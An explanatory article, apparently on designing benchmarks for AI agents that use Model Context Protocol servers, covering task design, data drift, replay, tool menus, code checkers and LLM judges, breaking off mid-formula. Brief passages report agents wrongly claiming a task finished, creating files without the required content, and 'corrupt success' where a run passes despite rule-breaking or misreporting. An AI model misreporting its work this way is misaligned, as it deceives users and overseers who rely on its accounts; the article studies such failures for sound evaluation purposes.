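# Building a benchmark for AI agents that use public Model Context Protocol servers: scoring results, scoring reasoning traces and analysing failures

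## What a benchmark of tool use over MCP servers measures

A language model by itself produces only text. An agent is a language model connected to tools that let it act, for example by searching a database, reading a file or sending a message. It repeatedly calls a tool, reads the output and decides what to do next, until it gives a final answer. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting agents to tools, and an MCP server is a program that offers a set of tools through it. A benchmark of tool use over MCP servers gives agents a fixed set of tasks and scores what they do. It tests tool orchestration, which means choosing, ordering and combining several tool calls, often on several servers, to complete one task.

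### The protocol and a single call

Anthropic introduced MCP in 2024. Granados (2026), in *MCP 2026 changes the rules*, describes the problem it addressed. A model without tools writes a list of steps for the user to carry out one by one, and has to guess what happened because it cannot see the results. Developers could connect models to tools before MCP, but each pairing tended to need its own adapter. Guo, Xu and colleagues, in *MCP-AgentBench*, note that connecting M agents to N tools this way takes M × N adapters. With a shared protocol, each agent and each tool needs only one, or M + N in all. Mo, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LiveMCPBench*, cited a figure of more than 10,000 servers, and by July 2026 the Model Context Protocol (2026) project counted close to half a billion downloads a month of its main software kits.

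The Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview* defines the host as the application that contains the model. The host runs one client for each server it connects to. A server may run on the same machine as the host or elsewhere on the internet. The protocol specifies how a server lists its tools, how a client calls one and how the server returns the result.

In an invented task, a walking club asks an agent to book the village hall in Ashby for 12 or 13 June, whichever day is more likely to be wet, and to report the day and the price. The agent has a weather server, which offers the tool `get_forecast`, and a bookings server, which offers `hold_hall` and `confirm_booking`. `hold_hall` reserves the hall provisionally and returns a price and a hold number, and `confirm_booking` takes the hold number and makes the booking final.

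The client first asks each server for its list of tools. For every tool the server returns a name, a description in ordinary language and an input schema, which is a machine-readable statement of the arguments and their types. From these entries the model picks a tool and fills in the arguments, and the client sends the call:

```json
{ "method": "tools/call",
  "params": { "name": "get_forecast",
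              "arguments": { "place": "Ashby", "date": "2027-06-12" } } }
```

The server answers with a result:

```json
{ "result": { "content": [ { "type": "text", "text": "Chance of rain: 80%" } ],
              "structuredContent": { "rain_percent": 80 },
              "isError": false } }
```

(Both messages omit some identifying fields.) The agent repeats the call for 13 June and gets 20. It then calls `hold_hall` for 12 June and receives a price of £45 and the hold number `h71c`. It passes that number to `confirm_booking` and tells the club that the hall is booked for 12 June at £45.

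The hold number links the last two calls. MCP has had no sessions since its July 2026 version, so a server cannot assume that two calls belong together. The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) recommends that a server return an explicit identifier and let the model pass it back. This lets a benchmark designer see from the arguments that one call used the result of another.

Some failures are also easy to see. If the date is in the past, the server can set `isError` to true and explain the problem, and the agent can correct the date and try again. The protocol has no such signal for a call that is valid but wrong, such as a well-formed request to hold the hall for 13 June, the dry day.

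### Result, action trace and reasoning trace

After the run, a benchmark could score four things. The final answer is the message to the club. The final state is the content of the bookings database, which should hold one confirmed booking for 12 June. The answer and the state together are the result of the run. An end-to-end metric is a score that depends only on the result. The action trace is the four calls with their arguments and outputs. The reasoning trace is the text, if visible, in which the model compared 80 with 20 and chose the 12th. The transcript is the complete record of the run, with the action trace, any visible reasoning and the final answer.

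These can conflict. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for developers, gives the example of an agent that says it has booked a flight, when the outcome that counts is whether the reservation exists in the database. In the hall example, an agent might pick 12 June by luck without checking the forecast. The answer and the booking would both be right, and only the action trace would show that the forecast calls were missing.

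Other mistakes don't show up in the calls. Suppose the model misreads the request as one for the drier day, then misreads the 80 as the chance of dry weather. The two errors cancel out, and it books 12 June. The answer, the database and all four calls are correct, so the errors are visible only in the reasoning text.

Not every task provides all four kinds of evidence. A task made up only of lookups, such as checking a forecast, leaves no new state to inspect. *MCP-Atlas* (Bandi, Hertzberg and colleagues, 2026) uses only such read-only tasks, to protect the live services behind its servers, and scores the final answer.

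The difference between the two traces matters most when comparing models. Every tool call passes through the benchmark's own software, so the action trace is always available. Reasoning text is available only if the model writes it and the provider releases it. Some models act without writing any, and some providers return only a summary or withhold the text. A score based on reasoning text would therefore have better evidence for some models than for others. Researchers often blur the distinction by using "traces" and "trajectories" loosely. Anthropic, for example, treats both words as synonyms for the whole transcript.

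### Task, attempt, harness and scorer

A task consists of a request, a set of available tools and a rule for success. *MCP-Universe* (Luo, Shen and colleagues, 2025) represents a task as τ = (G, C, T), where G is the goal, C is the background information the agent receives and T is the set of tools on the servers it may use. Its scoring function E(m, a, τ) equals 1 if model m, running in agent software a, completes task τ, and 0 otherwise. The success rate is the average of E over all tasks.

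The *a* in that formula is easy to overlook because leaderboards mostly list models. The software around a model controls which tools the model sees and how its output becomes a call, which can greatly affect the score. In *ETOM*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2025) ran the small model Qwen3-4B in several such set-ups. Its overall score was 34.81 when it had to rely on its memory of what tools might exist, and 60.35 when a search step first retrieved candidates from the catalogue.

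An attempt is one run of an agent on one task. A model's output varies from run to run, so a single attempt is weak evidence of reliability. In *DynamicMCPBench*, Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026) gave each agent three attempts at every task and counted a task as solved only if all three succeeded, a measure known as pass^3. The strongest models scored 7 to 8 points higher on single attempts than on pass^3.

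The harness is the software that runs the test. It gives the agent its task and tools, enforces limits such as a maximum number of calls, records the transcript and applies the scorer. The scorer can be a program, a person or an LLM judge, which is a language model that scores or classifies another model's output.

### Why orchestration is harder to test than one function call

A single function call is easy to score by comparing the tool name and arguments with the expected ones. Guo and colleagues argue that such tests show too little about whether an agent can finish a task over MCP, though their evidence is mainly a mismatch between the leaderboard for one such test and reports from real-world use.

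In *MCP-Bench*, Wang, Chang and colleagues (2025) checked the tool calls of 20 models by rule and had an LLM judge score the planning. In the top half of their ranking, between 98.1% and 99.9% of each model's calls matched the tool's input schema, so a test of call format would hardly have separated those models. Even the weakest model overall, Llama 3.1 8B, reached 89.4%. The gap was much wider on dependency awareness, the judge's score for respecting the order in which one tool's output feeds another. Llama scored 0.221 out of 1, while GPT-5, the strongest model, scored 0.649. A judge's scores are less reliable than a rule check, and newer models have since replaced all of these, but the contrast is too large to be explained by noise in the judge's scoring.

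In one failed run from MCP-Atlas, the user asked for the abstract of a 2024 paper on advertising controls, plus the date and locality of the company's own most engaging campaign. The agent found the abstract through a server for the arXiv paper archive. It then searched a memory server, found nothing about campaigns and reported that the data were unavailable. They were in Notion, a workspace application whose server the agent also had. The agent failed because it never queried Notion, so checking the calls it did make would not have revealed the error.

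Most tasks can also be done correctly in more than one way. The agent in the hall example could check 13 June first, or hold both days and let one lapse. A scorer that accepts only one recorded sequence of tool calls would mark these runs wrong. Guo and colleagues therefore did not record a correct sequence for each task, and they grade only the final answer.

Errors also accumulate over longer chains. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time, with independent errors, completes a five-step chain only 77% of the time. Across the 24 models that Kamiński and colleagues tested, the share of tasks solved fell from 39% for chains of one or two tools to 23% for three or four, and to 13% for five or more. Part of this drop may come from the scoring. Their harness answers calls from recorded server responses and returns an error when a call has no match in the recording, so a longer task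 gives an agent more chances to make an unmatched call.

### The benchmarks so far

MCP benchmarks began to appear in 2025. Some of the first reused older material. According to Luo and colleagues, MCP-RADAR adapted existing sets of programming and mathematics problems. In August 2025 three teams published benchmarks on real servers (MCP-Universe, MCP-Bench and LiveMCPBench), none with more than 231 tasks. Larger benchmarks followed, and each team reduced the work of writing tasks and checkers by hand in its own way. Dong and colleagues had language models generate most of the material for ETOM and simulated the servers' outputs. Bandi and colleagues had people write the tasks for MCP-Atlas but used an LLM judge for scoring, which checks the answer for specific facts. DynamicMCPBench is a framework that generates tasks from successful runs on any servers its user supplies.

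| Benchmark | Built by | Servers | Tools | Tasks | Scoring method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Universe | Luo and colleagues | 11 | 133 | 231 | Programs check format, answers and end states; pass or fail |
| MCP-Bench | Wang and colleagues | 28 | 250 | 104 | Rules check each call; LLM judge marks completion, tool use and planning |
| LiveMCPBench | Mo and colleagues | 70 | 527 | 95 | LLM judge compares the run with a list of key points; success or failure |
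| ETOM | Dong and colleagues | 491 | 2,375 | 2,075 | Program compares the chosen tools with the correct ones; no live calls |
| MCP-Atlas | Bandi and colleagues | 36 | 220 | 1,000 | LLM judge checks claims in the final answer |
| DynamicMCPBench | Kamiński and colleagues | 121 | 1,168 | 1,845 (750 in the main test) | Program checks for required effects in the action trace; final answer plays no part |

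The entry for MCP-Universe differs from the one in Dong and colleagues' comparison, which wrongly lists the benchmark as LLM-judged. Luo and colleagues wrote 84 evaluators for it in code, partly because an LLM judge lacks current information such as today's share price.

Scores from different rows are not comparable. Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, completed 29.44% of the tasks in MCP-Universe, 35.6% in MCP-Atlas and 78.95% in LiveMCPBench. The benchmarks differ in their tasks, tools and harnesses as well as their scorers, so it is impossible to tell from these figures how much of the spread comes from the scoring.

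None of the six teams bases its main score on reasoning text. Wang and colleagues come closest because they score planning, but their judge works from a summary of the run's execution. Dong and colleagues put end-to-end completion ahead of reasoning-trace analysis because it scales and gives an objective basis for comparing very different agents, and they rely on failure analysis for diagnosis. Their metric measures end-to-end completion only loosely, since it scores the selection of tools and no server carries out the task. Anyone who builds such a benchmark still has to decide whether to score the result alone or also the path and reasoning that led to it. If they score the result alone, it remains an open question how much of the missing information they can recover from patterns in the failures.

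## Choosing servers, tools and tasks

Before writing a scoring rule, the builders of a benchmark pick the servers, decide how to handle changing data, set which tools the agent sees and write the tasks. Each of these choices limits what the rule can measure. For instance, if the agent sees only the tools that a task needs, no scoring rule can measure how well the agent chooses among tools.

### Selecting servers and keeping them running

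Few public servers suit a benchmark. To build LiveMCPBench, Mo and colleagues started with 5,588 server configurations from an online marketplace. They removed every server that needed an API key, a credential that a service issues to each user, and then removed poor implementations by hand, which left about one in 80.

Anyone can install a benchmark without opening accounts if none of its servers require one, but such a benchmark leaves out private workspaces such as Notion and Slack. Bandi and colleagues kept servers that need accounts in MCP-Atlas, so a full live re-run requires credentials for some outside services. They looked for stable, well-documented servers that covered a range of fields and suited multi-step work. They also wanted each server to have several related tools, so that agents would face plausible wrong choices.

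Both teams package their servers in containers, which bundle a program with the software it needs so that it behaves the same way on any machine. Bandi and colleagues give each server its own container, restrict the files and network addresses it can reach, and restart it between tasks so that leftovers from one task cannot affect the next. They also pin each container to an exact stored image, which fixes the server's code and its supporting software.

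Recording only a version number would be riskier. *MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) traced 515 servers through 9,273 published versions. By the latest version, developers had modified 32.5% of the original tools and dropped another 22.1%. Many old versions no longer ran after web addresses and outside software had changed. Builders who want others to repeat their results should therefore keep the image itself.

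Changes to tools can also affect scores. When the same team had a language model alter the tools of 123 servers in realistic ways, task fulfilment fell by 13.7% for GPT-5.4 and by 14.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Two laboratories could therefore get different scores on the same tasks just because they used different server versions.

Benchmark builders cannot pin the version of a server that somebody else hosts. Liu and colleagues tested remotely hosted servers from 1,869 repositories every week, and the share that worked fell from 72.7% to 52.0% in 12 weeks. A benchmark that depends on remote servers may lose many of its tasks within a few months.

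Rate limits, which cap how many requests a service accepts in a given time, can also make runs fail. In an early test of their recordings, Kamiński and colleagues lost nine out of ten Wikipedia runs because their own parallel processes had overloaded the service. They then assigned each server to a single process. Similarly, if several agents share one account during an evaluation, one agent's traffic can cause another's failures. Bandi and colleagues deliberately keep rate limits and temporary errors in the test because real users meet them too, but this makes each score depend partly on luck.

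The last difficulty with public servers is their tool descriptions, which agents largely rely on to choose tools. According to Kamiński and colleagues, Hasan and colleagues (2026) found that 97% of MCP tool descriptions had at least one "smell", a surface sign of a likely defect. The figure doesn't measure how many of those defects would mislead an agent.

A benchmark builder can rewrite poor tool descriptions or leave them as they are. Rewriting them makes the test fairer to the agent, but the servers then no longer match the public ones. Kamiński and colleagues kept the original descriptions so that scores would not depend on the quality of a rewriting tool. However, if an agent given the original descriptions chooses the wrong tool, the builder cannot tell from the result whether the agent or the description was at fault.

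### Drift in live data

Pinning fixes a server's code but not the data behind it. Drift is change over time in what a live server returns to the same call. To measure it, Kamiński and colleagues took 246 of their reference trajectories, which are recorded sequences of tool calls known to solve a task. They sent the same calls to the live servers again, with no model involved, and compared the results with the recordings. Of the 938 calls that completed, 33% gave an identical result. The rates for some of the larger groups of servers were:

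| Type of server | Completed calls | Identical | Different result | Broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer tools | 29 | 90% | 10% | 0% |
| Finance and markets | 74 | 58% | 42% | 0% |
| Geography and weather | 30 | 27% | 60% | 13% |
| Law and compliance | 432 | 26% | 74% | 0% |
| Government statistics | 61 | 25% | 75% | 0% |
| Science and health | 47 | 19% | 81% | 0% |
| All servers | 938 | 33% | 67% | 0.4% |

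Developer tools did best, at 90%, because much of their content comes in fixed versions that people rarely rewrite. That figure comes from only 29 calls, so the true rate could easily be from about 74% to 96%. Scholarly and government sources did worst, at 19% to 25%. Many return search results whose ranking changes. Law servers supplied nearly half of the calls, mostly through one publisher's family of servers. Some of that publisher's servers reproduced perfectly and others almost never did, so the overall rate of 33% depends heavily on the mix of servers. An earlier measurement on far fewer servers gave 36%.

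The share of tasks with an outdated answer is probably well below 67%, because Kamiński and colleagues compared whole outputs and a task may depend on only one fact in each output. For example, a search server can reorder its results and still return the paper needed for the task.

Some servers also vary their output when nothing has changed. To allow for this, *ProbeID* (2026) made each call three times at the start to estimate the ordinary variation, and counted only larger changes as drift. After 24 hours, 4 of 59 tools had drifted. Kamiński and colleagues describe no such baseline and do not give the age of their recordings, so the two results are hard to compare. Neither gives a reliable weekly rate of drift.

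The table's 0.4% rate for outright breakage represents four calls, all to geography and weather servers. Another 320 calls failed for reasons that the team could not determine, and if all of those failures came from broken servers, the rate would be 26%. The weekly checks by Liu and colleagues also suggest a higher rate, but their servers were less reliable to begin with. More than a quarter were already failing in the first week, while every server in the other sample had supported at least one successful run.

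When a tool's answer changes but the call still succeeds, no error alerts the scorer. The agent reports the new value correctly, and a fixed answer key marks it wrong. A benchmark that reuses old answers would penalise agents more on science tasks than on developer tasks, whatever their abilities.

### What each remedy for drift gives up

The easiest remedy is to ask only questions whose answers stay the same. Bandi and colleagues told their task writers to use information that would remain valid throughout the evaluation period. Their MCP-Atlas task about advertising controls, for example, concerns a 2024 paper and campaigns that started between 2015 and 2023. This approach keeps the servers live and lets the agent take any route, but it excludes questions about current prices, weather or news, which are among the main reasons to give an agent live tools. Stable public facts may also appear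 in a model's training data. Bandi and colleagues therefore required every task to depend on external data, although a model could still happen to recall the answer. MCP-Universe includes questions about current information by using scoring programs that fetch the answer at the time.

Seeded data offer more control. The builder fills a server with known test data and restores them before each run. *MCP-GRANITE Benchmark* (2026) does this with a mock server, so repeated runs of a scenario start from identical conditions. Seeding also makes end states easy to check. In the hall example, the builder could load a few known bookings into the database and then look for exactly one new booking on 12 June. However, the data are only as varied as the builder makes them. Results from a mock server also do not show how quickly a live service would respond or how it would behave under load.

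*LiveMCP-101* (Yin, Shen and colleagues, 2025) works out the correct answers during the test. Each of its 101 tasks has an execution plan that lists the exact tool calls and arguments, with code to extract the needed values from the outputs. A language model drafted the plans, experts spent about 120 hours correcting them, and the team checked each plan in at least three runs. When an evaluation starts, a reference agent carries out the plan while the tested agent works from the request alone. An LLM judge then compares the two agents. Both agents see nearly the same data, so the tasks can involve information that changes daily.

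This method relies on the plan being right. One published task asks for the first five YouTube results for the phrase "AI-generated art tools", but its plan uses the query "AI art generator tutorial". An agent that follows the request literally may find other videos and lose marks because its results differ from the reference. The reference agent, itself a language model (GPT-4.1), can also make mistakes.

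Tasks that change shared data cause another problem. In the hall example, the reference agent might book the hall first, and the tested agent would then find it taken unless each had its own copy of the database. Comparisons of models over several months would also remain imperfect, because a question can become easier or harder as the data change, even if each answer matches the data of its day.

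Replay avoids this by answering an agent's calls with recorded server responses. In DynamicMCPBench, Kamiński and colleagues save the responses from the run that produced each task. When a tested agent makes a call, the harness looks for a recorded call with sufficiently similar arguments and returns its saved response. Every model then gets the same data whenever it is tested, and slow or failing live servers can't disrupt the test.

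Agents may make extra calls and, where the task allows it, make the recorded calls in a different order. But because unmatched calls return an error, an agent that takes a route the reference run never took will fail, even if the route would have worked on the live servers. In the team's own worked example, the task asks for a year of price history for three companies. The recorded run used `download` and never called `get_price_history`, which the task lists as an equally good alternative, so under the replay rule an agent that chose `get_price_history` would get an error. Kamiński and colleagues accept this limit to keep results comparable, and they treat their accuracy figures as lower bounds.

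Approximate matching has the opposite risk, which is that it can accept a wrong call. Suppose an agent mistakenly asks to hold the hall for 13 June, and the recording contains the same call for 12 June. Because the dates differ by only one character, a similarity test might return the recorded response for the 12th and hide the mistake, unless the scorer separately checks the date in the agent's call.

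A builder who simulates the tools needs no live server. For *MCPAgentBench* (unrelated to Guo and colleagues' MCP-AgentBench), Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) collected more than 20,000 definitions of real MCP tools and chose 141. A language model wrote a stand-in function for each, and experts corrected the code. The agent sees realistic names, descriptions and parameters, but the functions only imitate the real services.

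The team also edited tasks and tools until each of the 178 tasks had a single solution. A program can then compare the agent's calls with that solution exactly, or by tool name alone where several arguments would work. Scoring the agent's calls is fair here because there should be no valid alternative to penalise. But the benchmark therefore excludes tasks with several good solutions, which are common in real work. The simulation also leaves out much of what makes public servers difficult, such as temporary failures and very long results. Each server has only one tool, so the agent never has to choose among related tools on the same server.

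### Which tools the agent sees

After setting up the servers, the builder decides which of their tools to show the agent. Showing all of them is simple but soon becomes impractical. Yin and colleagues limited each task to 15 servers, with 76 to 125 tools, partly because OpenAI's interface allowed at most 128 tools per request. Kamiński and colleagues showed one model all 1,168 of their tools at once, which made each prompt at least ten times longer than in any other set-up. Its success rate on 150 tasks was 36.0%, compared with 44.0% when it was shown a short list. Each figure has a margin of error of about 8 points, so this is only weak evidence that a long list lowers the model's success rate.

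The agent can instead search a catalogue. In LiveMCPBench, each search returns the five tools that best match the agent's query. This resembles a large deployment, where nobody has picked the right tools in advance. The score then reflects the search software as well as the agent, because careful planning helps little if the search never returns the tool the task needs. In DynamicMCPBench, accuracy fell when agents depended on a search step.

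For each task, MCP-Atlas gives every agent the same menu of tools. The menu contains the tools in the reference trajectory and distractors, which are plausible tools that the task does not need. Menus range from 6 to 37 tools and average about 15, of which the task needs about four. Because the menu is fixed, differences in score come from the agent rather than from a search step, but the benchmark cannot measure whether an agent would find those tools in a large catalogue.

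The number of distractors is a poor guide to how hard it is to choose the right tools. The advertising task gives the agent 12 tools. The reference trajectory uses three, which search the arXiv archive, search Notion and query a Notion database. Three of the nine distractors are other Notion tools, which an agent could easily confuse with the right ones. But two others look up who owns an internet domain, and few agents would try those on a question about advertising campaigns.

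A distractor can even be useful. Bandi and colleagues count a tool as required if the reference trajectory uses it, and treat the other tools offered to the agent as distractors. An agent might read the campaign records with one of the other Notion tools and still answer correctly. If a scorer deducted marks for every distractor call, this agent would lose marks despite its correct answer.

Two experiments tested how much distractors matter. Kamiński and colleagues predicted that look-alike tools would raise the rate of calls to the wrong server by at least 15 percentage points compared with randomly chosen ones. The rise was 0.6 points for both models they tested, and accuracy stayed between 55% and 61% however they chose the distractors. Yin and colleagues varied the number of servers offered to the models from 6 to 15. Weaker models often did worse with more servers, while the performance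 of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 hardly changed.

These results are compatible because one team varied the kind of distractor and the other varied the number. They suggest that a controlled menu of a few dozen tools does little to separate strong models by how well they choose tools. A builder who wants to test that ability probably needs a much larger menu or a searchable catalogue.

### Writing the tasks

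MCP-Atlas prompts name no server, tool or parameter, and a second reviewer checks for names that have slipped in. Naming the tools would do part of the agent's planning for it. Kamiński and colleagues point out that nobody can work out a fixed list of required tools from a prompt without these names, which is a further reason not to score against one. They make an exception when several servers offer a tool under the same name and only one source is right. The prompt then has to name the server, because otherwise the agent could only guess.

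Writing tasks by hand is slow. Each MCP-Atlas task took an average of 4.6 hours of expert work, including checks and documentation, or about 4,600 hours for the full set. For LiveMCPBench, three computer science students proposed tasks and three others checked them. They kept 95 of 300 candidates.

Kamiński and colleagues automated the work by generating tasks from successful runs:

1. The software picks two, four or six related tools. They may be look-alikes, for example, or tools where one needs the output of another.
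2. A language model reads the tool descriptions and writes a goal that a user might have. Its instructions forbid it to invent file names or identifiers.
3. An agent pursues the goal on the live servers for up to 12 turns, and the software records the run.
4. If the run succeeds, a model from a different family turns the recording into a task. It writes a loosely worded request without tool names and a list of effect checkpoints. An effect checkpoint is a required tool effect or intermediate value that any accepted run must produce, by whichever listed tool. The model can also add forbidden actions and an order in which some effects must occur.
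5. A program scores the recorded run against the new task and discards the task if the run misses a required effect.

Each task starts from a run that reached its goal, but some generated tasks are still flawed. In the largest generation run, a quality check rejected about a quarter of the task specifications. The team then audited 100 tasks from the finished set by hand and judged 95 of them valid as written. The team was checking its own work and was not blinded, so an independent audit might find more faults. The final set also includes some tasks made before the program in step 5 was in use. In 104 of the 750 tasks in the main test, the recorded run does not produce all the effects that the task requires. Leaving these out raised every model's score by about six points but did not change the ranking.

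Automatic generation also tends to exclude the hardest problems, because a goal becomes a task only if an agent reaches it in step 3. Models may also find tasks easier when a related model wrote them. GLM-5.1 solved 71.9% of the tasks written by its own model family and 46.4% of the others. Across all the models with tasks from their own family, the average advantage was only 0.5 points, because other models did worse on those tasks. Using several model families to write the tasks keeps any one family from biasing the whole benchmark.

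Generated tasks also suit some scorers better than others. The recorded run supplies the responses for replay and the effects to look for in the action trace, but its final answer is less dependable. In the human review of DynamicMCPBench, the final answer was fully correct for only 79% of tasks. An end-to-end metric based on these answers would often score a correct agent as wrong, so a builder who wants such a metric would first have to correct the answers by hand.

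Bandi and colleagues designed their MCP-Atlas tasks around the final answer. Each task is written as τ = (G, C, T_expose, π\*, C\*), where the goal G and its context C make up the prompt, T_expose is the tool menu, π\* is a reference trajectory and C\* is a list of claims. A claim is one separately checkable fact that a correct final answer must contain, and a task has 4.7 of them on average. Unlike the formula for MCP-Universe, this one includes a known solution and an itemised answer.

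A run passes or fails based only on the claims, so it can depart from the reference trajectory without penalty. Bandi and colleagues use the trajectory to confirm that a task is solvable and, after a failure, to help locate the error.

The claims need to be written as carefully as the prompt. In the advertising task, the user asks for "the date of our campaign with the biggest engagement rate", in the singular. Three campaigns tie for first place, and the claims require the dates and localities of all three. An agent that reports only one has arguably done what the user asked, but it will not satisfy all the claims.

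None of the four parts can specify a required end state or a forbidden action, so an agent could edit the wrong record on its way to a correct answer and still pass. A high MCP-Atlas score is therefore not evidence that an agent can make changes safely.

In DynamicMCPBench, 12% of the tasks in the full set change data, and a forbidden action fails the run. Kamiński and colleagues run the servers for these tasks in sandboxes, where changes cannot reach a real service. Some of these tasks fail because a file or database table they mention is missing when the test runs. The team proposes preparing the starting data for each task when they create it. To score end states reliably, a builder therefore needs prepared starting data and usually a private copy of the server, even in a benchmark of public servers.

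## Scoring the result of a run

A benchmark needs a rule that turns each run into a score. The MCP benchmarks that Kamiński and colleagues cited in their July 2026 review of the field all scored a final answer, an outcome or a selection of tools. To score results, builders can use a program to inspect them, ask an LLM judge for one verdict on the whole run, or have a judge check the answer one fact at a time.

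### Why most designers rank agents by results

Several routes can lead to the same correct result. In January 2026 Anthropic advised developers that it is often better to "grade what the agent produced, not the path it took". Its engineers had found that tests for specific tool calls in a set order were too brittle, because agents regularly find valid approaches that the designer did not expect. MCP-Atlas, by Bandi and colleagues, follows the same principle, so an agent that repeats calls or requests a tool that does not exist can still pass if its answer contains the required facts.

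An end-to-end score also measures what users want. The walking club wants the hall for the right day and an accurate price, and has little reason to care which day's forecast the agent checked first. This argument is weaker when the agent's steps can themselves do harm, because an end-to-end score allows corrupt success, in which a run counts as a success even though the agent broke a rule or misreported something along the way.

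Results are easier to compare across models than traces, because models differ in whether they show their reasoning and whether they send tool calls one by one or several at once. The same scorer can handle an answer or a database record from any model.

Scoring results also saves the builder from labelling individual steps. In *MCPMark* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), agents made an average of 17.4 tool calls per task, so one attempt at all 127 tasks produces about 2,200 calls. To score the steps, someone would have to decide whether each call made sense given what the agent knew at the time, and repeat the work for every new model. The builder has to write a check on the result only once per task.

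Designers can misjudge the correct result as well as the correct path. Anthropic describes a flight-booking task in which Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the booking policy. The run failed under the benchmark's scoring rule, although the agent had found a better solution for the user than the one the designers had planned.

### Checks written in code

Luo and colleagues divide the 84 evaluators in MCP-Universe into three types. Four format evaluators check that the answer follows the required layout. Another 32 static evaluators compare the answer with a stored fact, such as a past share price or the number of goals a footballer scored. The remaining 48 are dynamic and fetch the correct answer when the test runs. They check answers to questions about tomorrow's weather, the price of a future flight or the number of issues in a GitHub repository.

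The team's objection that LLM judges lack current information applies only to a judge that works from memory. The judge in LiveMCP-101 can assess questions about current data because it receives an answer that a reference agent has just obtained. The team's other objections, that judges favour certain writing styles and sometimes invent facts, apply to any LLM judge.

Format checks can fail an agent that has found the right information. In MCP-Universe, Claude Sonnet 4 passed 98.29% of the format checks, while Gemini 2.5 Flash passed only 51.28%. A task fails if any check fails, so some of Gemini's failures may be correct answers in the wrong layout. The layout matters if another program will read the answer, but a human reader might hardly notice it. A builder who keeps format checks should therefore report their results separately, as MCP-Universe does.

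Wu and colleagues check the state the agent leaves behind. Their tasks use Notion, GitHub, a file system, a PostgreSQL database or a web browser. Each task starts from a prepared state. When the agent finishes, a script inspects the environment, and the harness then restores the original state. The scripts average 209.8 lines of code. One task asks the agent to collect contact details from a folder of files into a table. Claude Sonnet 4 passed, but Gemini 2.5 Pro failed because it created the required files with the wrong content, which a check that only looked for the files would have missed.

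A faulty script can be hard to spot, so the team tested each one before using it. An AI agent drafted the script. An expert then completed the task with help from a second agent and corrected the script until it matched the instructions. The expert also altered the final state to check that the script rejected wrong results. Other experts reviewed the tasks, and the team rechecked any task that no model had solved.

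Each task took three to five hours of expert work, or roughly 380 to 635 hours for the set. Bandi and colleagues argue that the effort of writing tasks and checkers by hand has kept benchmarks of this kind below 250 tasks. However, their own tasks, which have no scripts, took about as long to prepare. This suggests that careful task design accounts for much of the effort under either method, but because the work differed, it does not show which method takes less effort.

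A success rate needs a cost beside it, because a ranking by results alone treats a cheap success and an expensive one as equal. Wu and colleagues paid an average of $1.00 per task to run GPT-5 at medium reasoning effort and $9.18 to run Claude Opus 4.1, both models from 2025. One attempt at the full set cost about $127 and $1,166 respectively. GPT-5 solved 52.56% of the tasks and Claude Opus 4.1 solved 29.92%.

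The main weakness of scoring with code is that it can reject a correct answer over a detail. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research. The scoring program had marked "96.12" wrong because the answer key had "96.124991…", and some tasks were ambiguous or impossible to reproduce exactly. After researchers fixed these faults and gave the model less restrictive agent software, it scored 95%. They made these changes together, so the result doesn't show how much of the rise came from the scoring. A script can also be too lenient, because it checks only what its author thought of. An agent that tidies the contact table but also deletes an unrelated folder will pass unless the script checks that the folder still exists.

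### One verdict on the whole run

Some requests are hard to check with code. One task in LiveMCPBench asks for a PDF report, including a word cloud, on current trends in WeChat Reading, a Chinese reading app. Many different reports would be acceptable, and the right content changes from week to week.

Mo and colleagues give such runs to an LLM judge. It receives the task, a list of key points, the agent's final response, the history of tool calls and the tool descriptions, and it returns "success" or "failure". This metric is not strictly end-to-end, because the judge is instructed to fail an agent that took its information from memory instead of a tool, even if the answer is correct. The judge also does not inspect the final state, but infers from the history of tool calls that the PDF exists and has the right contents.

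Key points can also make the score depend on the path the agent took. The team published two lists for the WeChat task, one by human annotators and one by a language model. One list describes the finished report's title, location, summary and word cloud. The other includes creating a Word document and converting it to PDF, which is only one way to make the file. A judge that applied the second list literally would fail an agent that wrote the PDF directly.

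To test the judge, the team had people assess the runs of two Claude models on all 95 tasks. The default judge, DeepSeek-V3, agreed with them on 78.95% of the runs. The team also reports each model's pass rate and F1 score, a measure that combines false successes and missed ones. Working back from these figures gives the following counts for the 190 runs:

| | Judge: success | Judge: failure |
|---|---|---|
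| People: success | 116 | 14 |
| People: failure | 26 | 34 |

A judge that passed every run would have agreed with people on 130 of the 190, or 68%, so the actual judge's 79% is only a modest improvement. Its errors also mostly favour the agent. It passed 26 of the 60 runs that people marked as failures.

These errors doubled the gap between the two models. The judge scored Claude Sonnet 4 as completing 75 tasks and Claude Opus 4 as completing 67, while people scored them at 67 and 63. A lead of four tasks out of 95 could easily be chance.

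In 45% of the disagreements, the agent wrongly assumed that it had finished the task or had information it lacked, and the judge accepted the assumption. In one published case, the agent created the requested file without obtaining the information it was meant to contain, and the judge passed the run because the file existed. A script like those in MCPMark would have checked the file's contents, but someone would first have had to specify what they should be.

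Reassessing every run with Qwen2.5-72B as the judge lowered the scores of all 12 models, by only about 1 point for Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 but by more than 12 points for GPT-4.1 Mini. GPT-4.1 dropped from 38.95% to 27.37%. The order of the models changed little, with a rank correlation (Kendall's τ-b) of 0.88, where 1 means an identical order. Scores from different judges are therefore not comparable, even on the same runs, but the ranking is more likely to stay similar.

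A vote among several judges protects the builder from relying on a very poor one, but it is unlikely to do much better than a good judge alone. On Claude Sonnet 4's runs, a vote among ten models agreed with people 77.89% of the time, compared with 81.05% for DeepSeek-V3 alone and 58.95% for the weakest judge. In *SLR-Eval* (2026), a benchmark of software specification, a panel of nine judgments agreed with each of two human reviewers only about 1 percentage point more often than a single judgment did.

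Mo and colleagues suggest having the judge check each key point separately and find evidence for it in the raw tool outputs. The judge would then be less likely to overlook a missing step when the agent's final message sounds confident.

### Scoring claim by claim

In MCP-Atlas the judge also works on one item at a time, but it checks the final answer and isn't given the tool outputs. According to Scale, the company that built the benchmark, the judge receives the user's request, a single claim, the agent's final answer and the marking guidance. It gives 1 if the answer states the claimed fact correctly, 0.5 if it does so partly and 0 if the fact is missing or wrong, with a short reason. Scoring one model on all 1,000 tasks takes about 4,700 judgments, one for each claim.

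Coverage is the average mark. For a task with m claims and marks s₁ to sₘ:

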